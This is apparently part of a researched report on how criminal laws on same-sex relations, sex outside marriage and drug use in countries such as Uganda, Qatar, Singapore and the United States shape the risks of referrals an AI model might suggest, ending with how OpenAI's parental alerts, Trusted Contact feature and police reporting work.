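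| Country | What changed in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | Criminalised same-sex acts for the first time in its history |
| Niger | New offence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison |
| Senegal | Tightened its existing law; a wave of arrests followed |
| Ghana | Parliament passed a further anti-LGBT bill |
| Mali | First prison sentences under a law of December 2024 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | An appeal court restored the offence in 2025; a higher court struck it down in November 2026 |
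| Saint Lucia | Decriminalised same-sex acts |
| Botswana | Removed provisions that its courts had first struck down more than six years earlier |

The figure for Niger comes from *Niger adopts anti-LGBTQ law, threatens up to 20 years in prison* (Stewart, 2026). In Mali, two men received one-year sentences in October 2026, about a week after the murders of two other men suspected of being gay, according to *Mali* (Manoël-Florisse, 2026).

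Penalties elsewhere range from short prison terms to death. The death penalty could apply in seven of the 64 countries on the 2025 list. MambaOnline's *Global LGBTI Equality*, which reports the federation's 2024 data, lists five more where the legal position is uncertain: Afghanistan, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia and the United Arab Emirates. Trinidad's law allowed up to five years in prison for "buggery" and two for "gross indecency", according to Erasing 76 Crimes' *Court overturns gay sex ban in Trinidad and Tobago* (2026).

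Many laws against same-sex relationships have the same colonial origin as the offence of attempted suicide. Outright International's *Global Map* traces such laws in 48 countries to colonial rule or influence. A user in a former British colony may therefore face legal risk over both a suicide attempt and the relationship that led to it.

### Uganda's 2023 Act and the duty to report

*The Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2023* (Parliament of Uganda, 2023) makes a same-sex sexual act punishable by life imprisonment and an attempt by up to ten years. Consent is not a defence. "Aggravated homosexuality" carries the death penalty. It covers acts that are crimes almost everywhere, such as forced sex or sex with a child. It also covers consensual sex between adults if the offender has earlier convictions, or if the partner is at least 75, disabled or mentally ill.

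The last of these conditions could make a mental health referral dangerous to someone other than the user. Suppose a woman tells a counsellor that she is depressed and sleeps with her girlfriend. The Act doesn't define mental illness, so a written diagnosis of depression could help a prosecutor argue that the girlfriend has committed a capital offence. This example is based on a reading of the Act and doesn't describe a known case.

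"Promotion of homosexuality" carries up to 20 years in prison. The offence includes encouraging someone to commit a prohibited act, publishing material that encourages it, and running or funding an organisation that "normalises" it.

Section 14 originally required people to tell the police if they knew or reasonably suspected that someone had committed an offence under the Act or intended to. Failing to report was punishable only if the offence was against a child or a "vulnerable person", and the penalty was a fine or up to five years in prison. But the Act's definition of vulnerable people includes refugees and people who need special protection because of illness, so it could easily have covered a doctor's patients.

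Lawyers were exempt from the duty to report. Other professionals with a duty of confidentiality were not, but section 14 protected them from legal action if they broke confidentiality to report. A doctor could therefore have faced prison for not telling the police about a patient's relationship.

Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down all of section 14 on 3 April 2024. This included the immunity for people who broke professional confidences, according to the law blog Religion Clause (2024). The judges found that the duty to report would deter gay patients from seeking health care, according to *A Legal Analysis of the Constitutional Court Judgment in Hon. Fox Odoi-Oywelowo* (2024), a critical study by the civil liberties group Chapter Four Uganda.

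The court also struck down the offences of letting premises for homosexuality and of passing on a terminal illness through a same-sex act, but upheld the rest of the Act. According to the Judiciary of Uganda's *Constitutional Court pronounces itself on the Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2023 of Uganda* (2024), the court's main reasons were that the Act reflected Ugandan social norms, that elected representatives had passed it overwhelmingly, and that countries disagreed about whether human rights law protects sexual orientation.

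The judges' reasoning about health care is hard to limit to section 14. If patients avoid a doctor who must report them, they may also avoid one who can choose to report them, as long as same-sex acts carry a life sentence. Chapter Four Uganda makes a similar objection about mental health, which the court considered when it struck down the provision on terminal illness but not when it upheld the life sentence.

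The present appeal is unlikely to restore the duty to report. The petitioners are challenging only the provisions that survived, according to Chapter Four Uganda's *Hon. Fox Odoi-Oywelowo & 21 Others v Attorney General & 3 Others*. The Supreme Court hearing was postponed in March 2026 with no new date, i-Base reported. Even if the petitioners win, same-sex acts will remain punishable by life imprisonment under the Penal Code of 1950.

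### What a clinician, counsellor or landlord must do now

The Act no longer requires Ugandan clinicians to report patients, though child protection laws may still require a report about a patient under 18. The Act also no longer protects clinicians who volunteer the information from a claim for breach of confidence, but the possibility of a claim does little to help a patient who has already been detained.

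Some doctors may also work for the police. Human Rights Watch's *They're Putting Our Lives at Risk* (2025) describes police forcing people they suspect of homosexuality to undergo anal examinations, a discredited way of looking for "proof". The organisation considers these examinations torture and has asked the health ministry to ban them. A user with a stab wound still needs a hospital, and staff can usually treat the wound without knowing whom he sleeps with. A user who needs HIV prevention after sex has to disclose more, so the choice of clinic matters more.

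A counsellor has no duty under the Act to report either, but the offence of promotion is still in force. *LGBTQ inactivism in the context of enhanced criminalisation*, a 2026 briefing, says the offence essentially covers any support work for LGBTQ people. A counsellor might therefore fear prosecution for telling a gay client that there is nothing wrong with him, but not for urging him to change.

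The judgment leaves counsellors' legal position unclear. In its summary, Chapter Four Uganda reads the judgment as placing organisations that offer health care or legal representation to LGBT people outside lawful business. Later in the same analysis, it describes the court's finding more narrowly, as being about organisations that promote illegal activities. A cautious counselling service might turn gay clients away in case the broader reading is right.

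Landlords may now rent a home to a gay couple and don't have to report them, but evictions haven't stopped. More than a year after the ruling, Erasing 76 Crimes (2025) published a set of cases that included three evictions by landlords and local leaders and six arrests based purely on sexual orientation or gender identity. It also reported a fall in abuses by non-state actors, which would include landlords.

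If neighbours are threatening a user, for example, an assistant might suggest that he ask his landlord for help. But if he has to explain why they are threatening him, he could also lose his home.

Advice to talk to a parent or a religious leader can put that person at legal risk. Chapter Four Uganda's *Legal exposure for stakeholders under the Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2023* warns that parents who support a gay child could face charges of promotion or "child grooming", and that religious leaders could face them for accepting gay people into religious activities. Families can also be violent. *Report of violence and violations during the first 21 days* (2023), by the Human Rights Awareness and Promotion Forum (HRAPF), a Ugandan legal aid group, describes a client whose older brother stabbed him when he came to visit. An automatic alert to a teenager's parents could reveal the teenager's sexuality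 to a violent family.

### How police use phones and messages

Human Rights Watch reports that Ugandan police have posed as LGBT people on social media and dating apps to meet and arrest users. It also found that officers demanded money to release people from custody. An assistant that encourages an isolated user to meet other gay people online could therefore lead him to an undercover police officer.

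Police can profit from the Act without bringing a case to court. Kuchu Times (2026), a Ugandan LGBT news site, argues that the Act serves mainly as a means of extortion and control, because the threat of arrest is enough to make people pay. In its 2024 ruling, the Constitutional Court found no evidence that anyone was using the Act for blackmail. Accounts collected since then make that finding look outdated, but they don't show how common extortion is. Human Rights Watch spoke to 59 people, including activists, journalists and lawmakers, and the government bodies it wrote to didn't respond.

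In February 2026, Ugandan police arrested two women for allegedly kissing in public. The authorities cited pictures from the women's social media accounts as evidence, according to Erasing 76 Crimes' *Ugandans Wendy and Denise speak out after imprisonment for kissing* (2026). The authorities withdrew all charges in July, La Jiwe reported in *Ugandan authorities drop case against two women accused of kissing in public* (2026). By then the women had spent close to five months in prison and on bail.

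A picture of a kiss doesn't prove a sexual act as the Act defines it. A conversation with an assistant could be more incriminating, because a user who asks about sexual health or a difficult relationship may describe such an act in writing on a phone that police can seize.

### Hostile counsellors and visible listings

A general counselling service may be dangerous even if it never contacts the police. Some counsellors condemn gay clients, and others offer conversion practices, which try to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity through therapy, prayer or pressure. Ugandan law also treats homosexuality as something to correct, since section 16 allows a court to order "rehabilitation" for anyone it convicts.

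An organisation's name may not reveal its views. According to Human Rights Watch, the Family Life Network, a registered Ugandan organisation, has campaigned against homosexuality and held press conferences at which "ex-gay" speakers said that others had recruited them. It also opposed the petitions against the Act in court. Its name sounds as if it might offer family counselling, so a model that searched the web for family support in Kampala could easily suggest such a group to a gay teenager.

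ThroughLine's rule against judging callers for their sexual orientation is meant to prevent this kind of referral, but a helpline in Uganda that openly followed the rule might fear prosecution for promoting homosexuality.

A public listing can expose services that are friendly to LGBT people. Ugandan authorities have raided and suspended organisations that support LGBT people, and have raided shelters for homeless LGBT people. An organisation convicted of promoting homosexuality can lose its licence and be fined up to 50,000 "currency points", or one billion Ugandan shillings. If a directory labels a group as a specialist in sexual identity and gives its address, the police can use the entry to find it.

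Leaving every such group out of a directory would protect the groups but hide them from the people they exist to help. The directory could instead ask each group whether it wants to be listed and, if so, publish only a chat service or phone number. The group would still have to decide how to tell a frightened caller from a police officer pretending to be one.

### When a rape complaint becomes a confession

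Most victims of the violence that HRAPF recorded in 2023 didn't go to the police, because they feared being arrested once officers learned of their sexuality. A complaint of sexual violence can itself provide the evidence against the victim.

In November 2026, Uganda's Constitutional Court extended the offence of indecent assault, which had covered only women and girls, to male victims, according to Uganda Online's *Ugandan Courts Deliver Landmark Rulings on Men's Rights, Murder, and Corruption* (2026). But if a man reports another man for assault and the accused convinces the police that they are lovers, both men become suspects, because consent is no defence under the Anti-Homosexuality Act.

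Women face the same problem in countries that punish sex outside marriage. A woman who reports a rape normally says that sex took place and that she didn't consent. If the police accept the first claim and reject the second, her report amounts to an admission of illegal sex.

This happened to Marte Dalelv, a 24-year-old Norwegian interior designer working in Qatar. On a business trip to Dubai in March 2013, she asked hotel staff to call the police, and she said the staff asked her whether she was sure. She told the police that a colleague had raped her. They took her passport and held her for several days, until she managed to phone her family, who alerted Norwegian diplomats.

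Dalelv later said that the sex had been consensual, which she explained her manager had advised her to say to make the case go away. Instead, prosecutors added a charge of making a false statement. In July 2013 a court sentenced her to 16 months in prison for that charge, sex outside marriage and drinking alcohol without a licence. The man she had accused was sentenced to 13 months for sex outside marriage and drinking, but was not convicted of rape. After an international outcry, Dubai's ruler pardoned her within a week and she got her passport back.

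Paola Schietekat, a Mexican economist, was working in Doha for the committee organising the 2022 World Cup. In June 2021, by her account, a man she knew broke into her flat at night and attacked her, leaving bruises. She got a medical certificate and went to the police with the Mexican consul. The man then claimed that he and Schietekat were in a relationship, and she said the police wanted her phone to check whether this was true.

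Schietekat became a suspect in a case about sex outside marriage and faced a possible penalty of seven years in prison and 100 lashes. She left Qatar later that month with her employer's help. The authorities cleared the man of assault, she said, because no camera covered the door of her flat. She published her story in February 2022, and Qatar closed the case against her that spring.

The police investigated Schietekat even though she had done much of what a careful adviser would recommend. She had seen a doctor, kept evidence of her injuries and brought a diplomat. Both women also had governments, newspapers or employers willing to pressure the authorities, which a domestic worker from a poorer country may not have.

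### The law in the two countries now

The United Arab Emirates has changed its law since Dalelv's conviction. Under the criminal code that took effect in January 2022, consensual sex outside marriage still carries at least six months in prison, but prosecutors can act only if a husband or guardian complains. The complainant can end the case by withdrawing the complaint. The country has also relaxed its rules on alcohol.

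An unmarried foreign woman in Dalelv's position would probably be much safer today, because she could be prosecuted only if her father in Norway complained. A woman could still face prosecution if her husband doesn't believe her or her guardian thinks she has disgraced the family. An assistant that urged such a woman to tell her family first could send her to the one person whose complaint would allow a prosecution. Making false statements also remains an offence, so a woman who withdraws a true accusation under pressure may still incriminate herself.

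Qatar's law is harsher. Article 281 of its 2004 Penal Code punishes consensual sex outside marriage with up to seven years in prison and does not require a relative to complain first. Muslims can also face flogging. A woman in Doha who reports a rape therefore depends heavily on the police and prosecutors believing her, particularly if she knows the man and her phone contains friendly messages to him.

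Advice to report an assault to the police would thus carry different risks in Dubai and Doha. The risks would also depend on whether the user is married, is Muslim or knew her attacker, and she may not have mentioned any of these.

### What is lost without a report

Giving no referral can also harm a user, sometimes within days. Medicine that can prevent HIV infection must be started within 72 hours of the assault, and emergency contraception works only within about five days. Injuries may need immediate treatment. If an assistant discouraged a user from going to the police and didn't mention a doctor, she could be left with an infection or a pregnancy she might have avoided.

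Hospital staff who suspect an assault may call the police, and an unmarried woman who asks for emergency contraception may have to explain why she needs it. If there is time, a lawyer or a local women's organisation may be able to tell the user which hospitals do this. A user who is bleeding heavily or has a head injury needs treatment even if the police come.

Physical evidence also disappears quickly, because washing and time remove traces of the attacker and bruises fade. In some countries, including the United States, a victim can have a forensic examination without deciding whether to involve the police. Where that isn't possible, a woman who waits until she has left the country may be safer from prosecution but have little physical evidence of what happened.

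Without a report, the police also have no reason to keep the attacker away from her. Schietekat's attacker knew where she lived. A woman who shares a home or workplace with her attacker may be in more danger from him than from the law, and she may need somewhere else to sleep that night before she can decide whether to go to the police.

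## Drug use and overdose

If a user's friend has collapsed after injecting heroin, the friend may die within minutes without help. The law matters here mainly because fear of it may stop people from calling an ambulance. A user who has smoked methamphetamine every day for a year and wants to stop usually has time to choose whom to tell. The law can determine which services are safe for that user to approach, because in some countries a doctor must report the patient to the narcotics police.

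### What American overdose laws cover

Good Samaritan overdose laws shield people from some drug charges when they call for help. New Mexico passed the first in 2007. Wyoming was the last state to pass one, in 2025, according to LAPPA's *Good Samaritan Fatal Overdose Prevention and Drug-induced Homicide* (2025), a survey by an American legal research group. All 50 states and the District of Columbia now have such a law, but US territories such as Puerto Rico don't.

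| What the law explicitly protects against | Jurisdictions, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Prosecution for low-level drug possession | 48 |
| Arrest for low-level drug possession | 26 |
| Charges over drug paraphernalia, such as pipes | 40 |
| Penalties for violating probation or parole | 28 |

In Texas and Utah, callers can still face charges and have to raise the overdose call as a defence in court. Iowa instead restricts the use of evidence that police gather because of the call. If a law protects callers from prosecution but not from arrest, a caller could spend a night in jail before a prosecutor drops the case.

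Most of these laws also protect the person who overdosed. LAPPA lists Alabama, Indiana, Oklahoma and Wisconsin as exceptions. It also lists Maine, but the Maine statute quoted in the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Interventions to Reduce Overdose Mortality* does cover that person.

To be protected, callers often have to stay until help arrives and cooperate with the emergency crew. Five states require them to be the first to call, or to reasonably believe that they are. Seven limit how many times a person can use the protection. In Ohio the limit is two, and people on probation or parole can't use the protection at all, according to *It's a last straw situation*, a study of overdose responses in rural Ohio.

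The main gaps are:

- **Outstanding warrants.** Most laws don't stop police from arresting a caller whom a court already wants.
- **Dealing.** Protection usually covers possession, not sale, though a few states also protect people who share drugs.
- **Homicide.** In 35 states and the District of Columbia, prosecutors can use a specific law to charge someone who supplied a drug that killed another person. Only eight states let the supplier use a prompt call for help as a defence.
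- **Other offences.** Most laws don't cover trespassing or public intoxication, and they may not cover a child abuse charge against a pregnant woman.
- **Immigration.** A state law doesn't bind federal immigration authorities. A drug conviction can make a non-citizen deportable, and admitting to a drug offence can be enough to bar someone from entering the country. Preventing a state prosecution removes some of this risk but not all of it.

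In 2022, Maine reversed the usual approach with a law that protects callers, helpers and the person who overdosed from arrest and prosecution for every crime except those on a list. The Network for Public Health Law says few of the listed crimes would come up in an ordinary overdose call, and it wants other states to copy the law.

### One protected caller and one unprotected caller

Suppose two friends in Los Angeles have each bought a little heroin for themselves, and one of them stops breathing. The other calls 911 and doesn't interfere with the emergency crew. Under California law, it is then not a crime for either of them to possess the drug for personal use or to be under its influence. The protection doesn't expressly extend to probation, so a caller whose probation forbids drug use could still face consequences for violating it.

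Since 2024, California has defined seeking medical assistance to include written messages and smartwatch data. It is unclear whether a message to an AI assistant would count, and such a message would not bring an ambulance.

Suppose a man in Alabama gives a friend what he thinks is an ordinary opioid pill. It contains fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, and the friend collapses. The man calls 911, gives his real name and stays. Alabama law protects him from prosecution for misdemeanour possession, but if the friend dies, he could face a manslaughter charge. The offence covers giving a drug away as well as selling it. Not knowing about the fentanyl is no defence, and neither is having called for help.

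Telling this man that the law protects him would be misleading. But the manslaughter charge applies only if his friend dies, so calling for help quickly may be both his best legal option and his friend's best chance of survival.

### Whether the laws increase calls or save lives

People who use drugs have reason to doubt these protections. The Network for Public Health Law cites a study in which about one in ten ambulance responses to overdoses in Indianapolis ended with someone in jail. In a national study, about one in five law enforcement agencies reported responding to a call and then jailing people who had overdosed.

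Stories about prosecutions can also discourage people from calling 911. A participant in *We do it ourselves*, a study of harm reduction in Texas, had heard of a person who took their overdosing spouse to hospital and went to prison after the spouse died. The account is second-hand, but someone deciding whether to call may have no better information.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 17 studies for *Drug Misuse* (2021). The four that compared opioid-related death rates all linked Good Samaritan laws to lower rates. One found a statistically significant fall of 15%, which chance alone was unlikely to explain. Two found falls of 11% to 14% that were not statistically significant. The fourth studied five states and had mixed results, with falls of 1% to 16%. GAO concluded that the findings suggest a pattern of fewer deaths, but that the research is limited.

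A later study suggests that the strength of the protection matters. In *Good Samaritan laws and overdose mortality in the United States*, Hamilton, Davis and colleagues (2021) analysed deaths in more than 3,000 counties from 2013 to 2018. Two years after a state had both a law protecting callers from arrest and a law easing access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, overdose deaths were 7% lower and opioid deaths were 10% lower than in states without these laws. States whose laws protected callers only from later steps, such as prosecution, showed no significant reduction.

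This fits the idea that people fear the police coming to the door more than a later trial. But many states passed the two kinds of law at about the same time, so the 7% can't be credited to Good Samaritan laws alone. States that chose stronger protection may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

There is some evidence that the laws increase calls, but mainly among people who know about them. Studies in GAO's review found that these people were more likely to call 911, but that awareness varied widely among both the public and the police. The effect of passing a law may also be temporary. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* examined reports from people in Pittsburgh who had responded to overdoses and found that they called 911 in only 16% of cases. Calls rose briefly after Pennsylvania's law took effect in 2015, but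 in the last six months of the study people called in fewer than 6% of cases.

Fear of arrest is only one possible reason for the fall. Some people may have thought an ambulance was unnecessary once naloxone had worked. That assumption is dangerous because the overdose can return up to 90 minutes later as the naloxone wears off, so SAMHSA recommends calling 911 even after the person has revived.

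An assistant could tell users about these laws, but it would need to know the user's state and some of the facts to do so accurately. In an emergency, it should advise calling for help before asking about them. Outside the United States, there may be no such law. New Zealand's parliament was still considering a bill in June 2026, according to Kolodziej, Judge and colleagues in *Good Samaritan overdose laws can help reduce preventable deaths*. They cite a 2025 survey of people at risk of drug harm in which 39.6% said they would worry about calling 111, the emergency number, if someone reacted badly to an illicit drug. They also describe a coroner's case in which a woman thought several times about calling an ambulance for her fiancé but never did.

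Kolodziej and colleagues estimate that a law could save 15 to 23 lives a year in New Zealand. That figure assumes that the larger reductions found in some American studies would also occur in New Zealand, which has a different drug supply. The briefing urges the country to adopt such a law. Two of its five authors work for the New Zealand Drug Foundation, and a third sits on the foundation's board.

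### Singapore: the doctor must report

In the United States, federal rules generally require consent or a special court order before an addiction treatment programme can give police a patient's records for use against that patient. In Singapore, a doctor who reasonably suspects that a patient is a drug addict must report the patient within seven days.

A doctor's duty to report is in regulation 19 of Singapore's *Misuse of Drugs Regulations*, which still contained it in May 2026. The report goes to both the Director of Medical Services and the head of the Central Narcotics Bureau (CNB), the drug enforcement agency. It must include the patient's name, identity card number, address and suspected drug, and the doctor's grounds for suspicion. A doctor who fails to report faces a fine of up to 5,000 Singapore dollars, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

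In September 2025 Singapore extended doctors' duty to report patients to cover those suspected of using etomidate, an anaesthetic that some people inhale from vapes known as Kpods. Users whom doctors report can be investigated and prosecuted, unlike those who come forward willingly, according to The Star's *All medical practitioners must report Kpod cases to the Singapore govt* (2025).

Singapore treats people more leniently if they turn themselves in. Since 16 May 2026, first-time drug users who surrender in person to the police or the Central Narcotics Bureau (CNB) no longer go to a drug rehabilitation centre, according to CNB's *Where do adult drug abusers go when caught?*. They instead receive community supervision with compulsory case management, which can last up to five years, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Duration of supervision, penalties and rehabilitation help under new surrender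 regime* explains. People can't use the scheme if they are wanted or already under investigation, or if they have surrendered more than twice before, The Star reported.

Suppose a 24-year-old in Singapore tells an assistant that he smokes methamphetamine and wants to stop. The assistant suggests that he see his family doctor, who reports him. If the Central Narcotics Bureau (CNB) opens an investigation before he surrenders, he may lose access to the more lenient scheme. Going to the CNB first could therefore be legally safer than going to a doctor, but most assistants would probably suggest the doctor.

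But surrender isn't safe for everyone. Singapore's drug law treats giving a drug to a friend as trafficking, so a user who has shared drugs should speak to a lawyer before an officer. People who complete their time in a rehabilitation centre normally have no criminal record, according to CNB's *Where do youth drug abusers go when caught?*, but if they are also under investigation for another offence, prosecutors may charge them with drug consumption too.

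Despite these rules, hundreds of people have sought help at Singapore's Institute of Mental Health over vaping or etomidate, Sun (2026) reported in *Hundreds of vape, Kpod addicts have sought help at IMH*. Nobody knows how many others stayed away because of the reporting duty.

### Indonesia: the user or the family must register

Article 55 of Indonesia's 2009 Narcotics Law requires adults with an addiction to report themselves, or their families to report them, to a health centre, hospital or rehabilitation institution that the government has designated. Parents must report an under-age child with an addiction. As passed, the law allowed up to six months' confinement for adults who deliberately failed to report themselves and for parents who deliberately failed to report a child. Other relatives who deliberately failed to report faced up to three months.

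The law gives people who register some protection from prosecution. It exempts reported children, as well as adults receiving treatment at a designated institution, for up to two courses of treatment. Without that exemption, they could face up to four years in prison for using drugs such as methamphetamine or cannabis.

A new criminal code took effect in January 2026 and changed how Indonesian law sets many penalties, so the 2009 terms may no longer be accurate. An assistant should check the current law before quoting any of them.

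When a mother in Jakarta asks an assistant for help with her addicted 16-year-old son, the clinic it suggests affects their legal position. A private counsellor outside the designated system may help him, but seeing one may not satisfy her duty to report his addiction or exempt him from prosecution. Registering him gives him legal protection but also creates an official record of his addiction. An assistant that promised her confidential help without mentioning the register would leave out something she needs to know.

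### Why governments register and detain people

Governments argue that registration brings people into treatment who would otherwise stay hidden. The CNB says its surrender scheme is meant to encourage more first-time users to seek help. Indonesia's 2011 regulation on compulsory reporting describes it as a way to fulfil people's right to treatment, involve families and give the government information for its drug policy. Registration can also keep people out of prison. A government might add that addiction can impair judgement, so people who are left to volunteer may get treatment too late.

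Several countries in East and Southeast Asia go further and detain people for treatment. In China, police can order two years of compulsory detoxification without a trial and extend it by up to a year. Malaysia's *Drug Dependants (Treatment and Rehabilitation) Act 1983*, in its 2006 reprint, allows authorities to detain suspected drug users for testing and courts to order treatment. Malaysia amended the Act in 2024.

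In 2012, twelve UN bodies, including the WHO and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, jointly called on governments to close compulsory drug detention centres and release the people in them. They recommended voluntary treatment in the community instead. UN agencies repeated the call in 2020, during the pandemic. The statements concern detention and don't address whether a country may require people to register.

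There is little evidence that compulsory treatment works better than voluntary treatment. A 2016 review led by Dan Werb found only nine suitable studies, of which two reported benefits and two found more reoffending. In Malaysia, Martin Wegman and colleagues followed people with opioid dependence after they left either compulsory centres or voluntary centres that offered methadone. The median time to relapse was 31 days for the compulsory group and 352 for the voluntary group. The researchers didn't assign people to the centres at random, and methadone itself may explain much of the difference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that detention works better.

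American evidence is less direct. *The impact of civil commitment laws for substance use disorder* (Cochran, Chindavong and colleagues, 2024) compared states that allow involuntary commitment for addiction with states that don't. Opioid death rates did not differ significantly over 2010 to 2021 as a whole, but they were higher in the commitment states in 2020 and 2021. Because the study compared whole states, it can't show what happened to the people courts committed.

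Singapore's figures on etomidate can't show whether supervision reduced reoffending either, because there is no comparison group. Lai (2026) reports in *MOH and HSA tighten measures against etomidate reoffenders* that 367 of the 1,544 offenders caught in about a year reoffended.

### Services that carry less legal risk

Naloxone programmes give people naloxone and teach them how to use it. LAPPA's *Overdose Reversal Agent Access* shows that every American state has a law making the drug easier to obtain. A user can therefore often get it in advance without telling a doctor about an addiction. However, naloxone reverses only opioid overdoses, and somebody else usually has to give it because a person who has overdosed is often unconscious.

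Peer groups such as Narcotics Anonymous don't require members to register or give their full names. They can suit someone who wants support without a medical record, but they can't manage a dangerous withdrawal from alcohol or sedatives. Anonymity is a custom rather than a legal guarantee, so if a member describes a crime, another member could tell the police.

Anonymous overdose lines help people who use drugs alone. A caller to the American line Never Use Alone gives a location before taking the drug and stays on the phone. If the caller stops responding, the operator sends emergency services. The caller has agreed to this in advance, unlike someone who receives an active rescue from a crisis line. Police may still come with the ambulance, and Alabama's Good Samaritan law would protect the operator who called for help but not the person who overdosed.

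These services depend on local law and funding, so an assistant can't assume they exist elsewhere. A user in Singapore could still speak to a lawyer or a peer group before seeing a doctor. Regulation 19 applies only to medical practitioners, but a counsellor at a clinic may share notes with a doctor who has to report. An assistant would need to know who reads a service's notes before describing it as confidential.

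## What AI companies pass to families, police and governments

A clinic has notes on what a user has disclosed, and the AI company has the conversation itself. The company's staff can sometimes read the conversation and tell someone else. OpenAI may alert a parent or a contact the user has chosen, report the user to the police, or hand over data at a government's request.

### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT can alert a parent only if the parent and the teenager have linked their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. After that, alerts are on by default, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. An automated system flags messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress. If they find any, the parent gets an email, a text or a push notification. The alert describes the general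 concern and links to helplines and advice, but the parent can't read the conversation.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and argued that this was better than staying silent. That is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation at home, but it is harder to defend for a teenager whose parents are violent.

Alerts to parents now cover more than self-harm. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). In August it announced alerts about eating disorders. None of these categories includes pregnancy, drug use or sexuality, but a parent who learns that a child is in distress will want to know why, and the reason may be one of those.

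A 16-year-old in Kampala might write that she wants to die because her father has found out about her girlfriend. If her father is the linked parent, the alert goes to him and to nobody else in the family, because a teenager can link with only one parent at a time. As OpenAI describes it, the reviewers judge how distressed she is but do not check whether the parent is the cause. She can unlink the accounts at any time, but her father will be notified.

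In practice, parents may never receive the alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had testers pose as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating but triggered no alerts, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (updated October 2026). Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026). The institute's wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts that had built up weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

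OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited the several hours a new link takes to activate. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several of the accounts had been linked longer than that and still produced nothing, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

The test covered too few accounts to give a failure rate. It also can't show whether the automated system missed the messages or reviewers read them and decided against an alert. The institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. The four alerts are consistent with this, but four is a small number. If the institute is right, a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time is the least likely to set off an alert.

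The same tests found that ChatGPT named hotlines less often after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August. On prompts that clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. ChatGPT also encouraged teenagers more often to talk to a trusted adult. That is probably worse for the girl in Kampala, since she fears the adults nearest to her. A missed alert would happen to protect her.

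### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name one other adult as their Trusted Contact, who has a week to accept the invitation. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to the contact directly. Trained reviewers then read the exchange, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message.

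The advance warning is a real safeguard. OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that if users don't see the warning, no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose and no alert will go out. OpenAI's description of parental alerts contains no such promise to teenagers. A user who sees the warning has some time to call the contact first or remove them in the settings, although it isn't clear whether removing them then would stop the alert.

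OpenAI's sample message gives the user's name and states that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, but it includes no transcript. It advises contacts to call local emergency services or a crisis line if they are worried about immediate safety.

In Bangladesh, a contact who follows that advice and calls 999 will reach the police. The message leaves out what the user told the assistant, so the contact can't tell whether the user has swallowed pills, described a plan or talked about an attempt last year. A frightened sister will assume the worst. She is right to call if the user has taken an overdose, but if the user was describing last year's attempt, the call brings a constable to the door when there is no emergency, and she may tell him why she was worried.

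OpenAI offers the feature in "most countries and territories", so it may well be available in places that punish attempted suicide. The message would be weak evidence for a prosecutor there, since talking about suicide isn't an offence under section 309. But it would be on someone else's phone, beyond the user's control.

Trusted Contact is still safer than a parental alert for someone with a dangerous family, because the user chooses the recipient. A gay man in Kampala could pick a friend who already knows he is gay, but he would have to do so in advance. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setup may be difficult for someone in crisis, and even a user who completes it has to wait for the contact to accept.

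An hour is also a long time to wait after an overdose, and OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service. OpenAI may not always meet even the one-hour target. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages, although these may not be the people who review Trusted Contact cases.

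### When OpenAI reports a user to the police

OpenAI set out its position on adults in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It wrote that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. But a small team reviewed threats to other people and could ban the account, and the company might go to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

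Three weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced another rule for minors in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. At the end of that month OpenAI was still working out when and how to do this. Its current description of parental controls mentions alerts to parents but not contact with police, so it is unclear whether the plan ever became a working procedure.

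If it did, the rule that applies to a user would depend on how old OpenAI thinks they are. It estimates age partly from how people use ChatGPT and, in Altman's account, treats them as under 18 when in doubt. If the system took a 19-year-old student in Dhaka for a 16-year-old, she would lose the protection of the adult rule, and since she probably has no linked parent, OpenAI would have nobody to contact before the authorities. She could correct the mistake by confirming her age through the outside verification company Persona, but she is unlikely to think of that in a crisis. The opposite mistake also happens. When the Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that the user was 13, the chatbot acknowledged the age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

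OpenAI has since become more willing to report threats against others. Much of the public pressure to do so came from a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June, after an automated flag and a human review, but hadn't told the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The company's vice president of global policy explained this in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI found a second account after the attacker's name became public.

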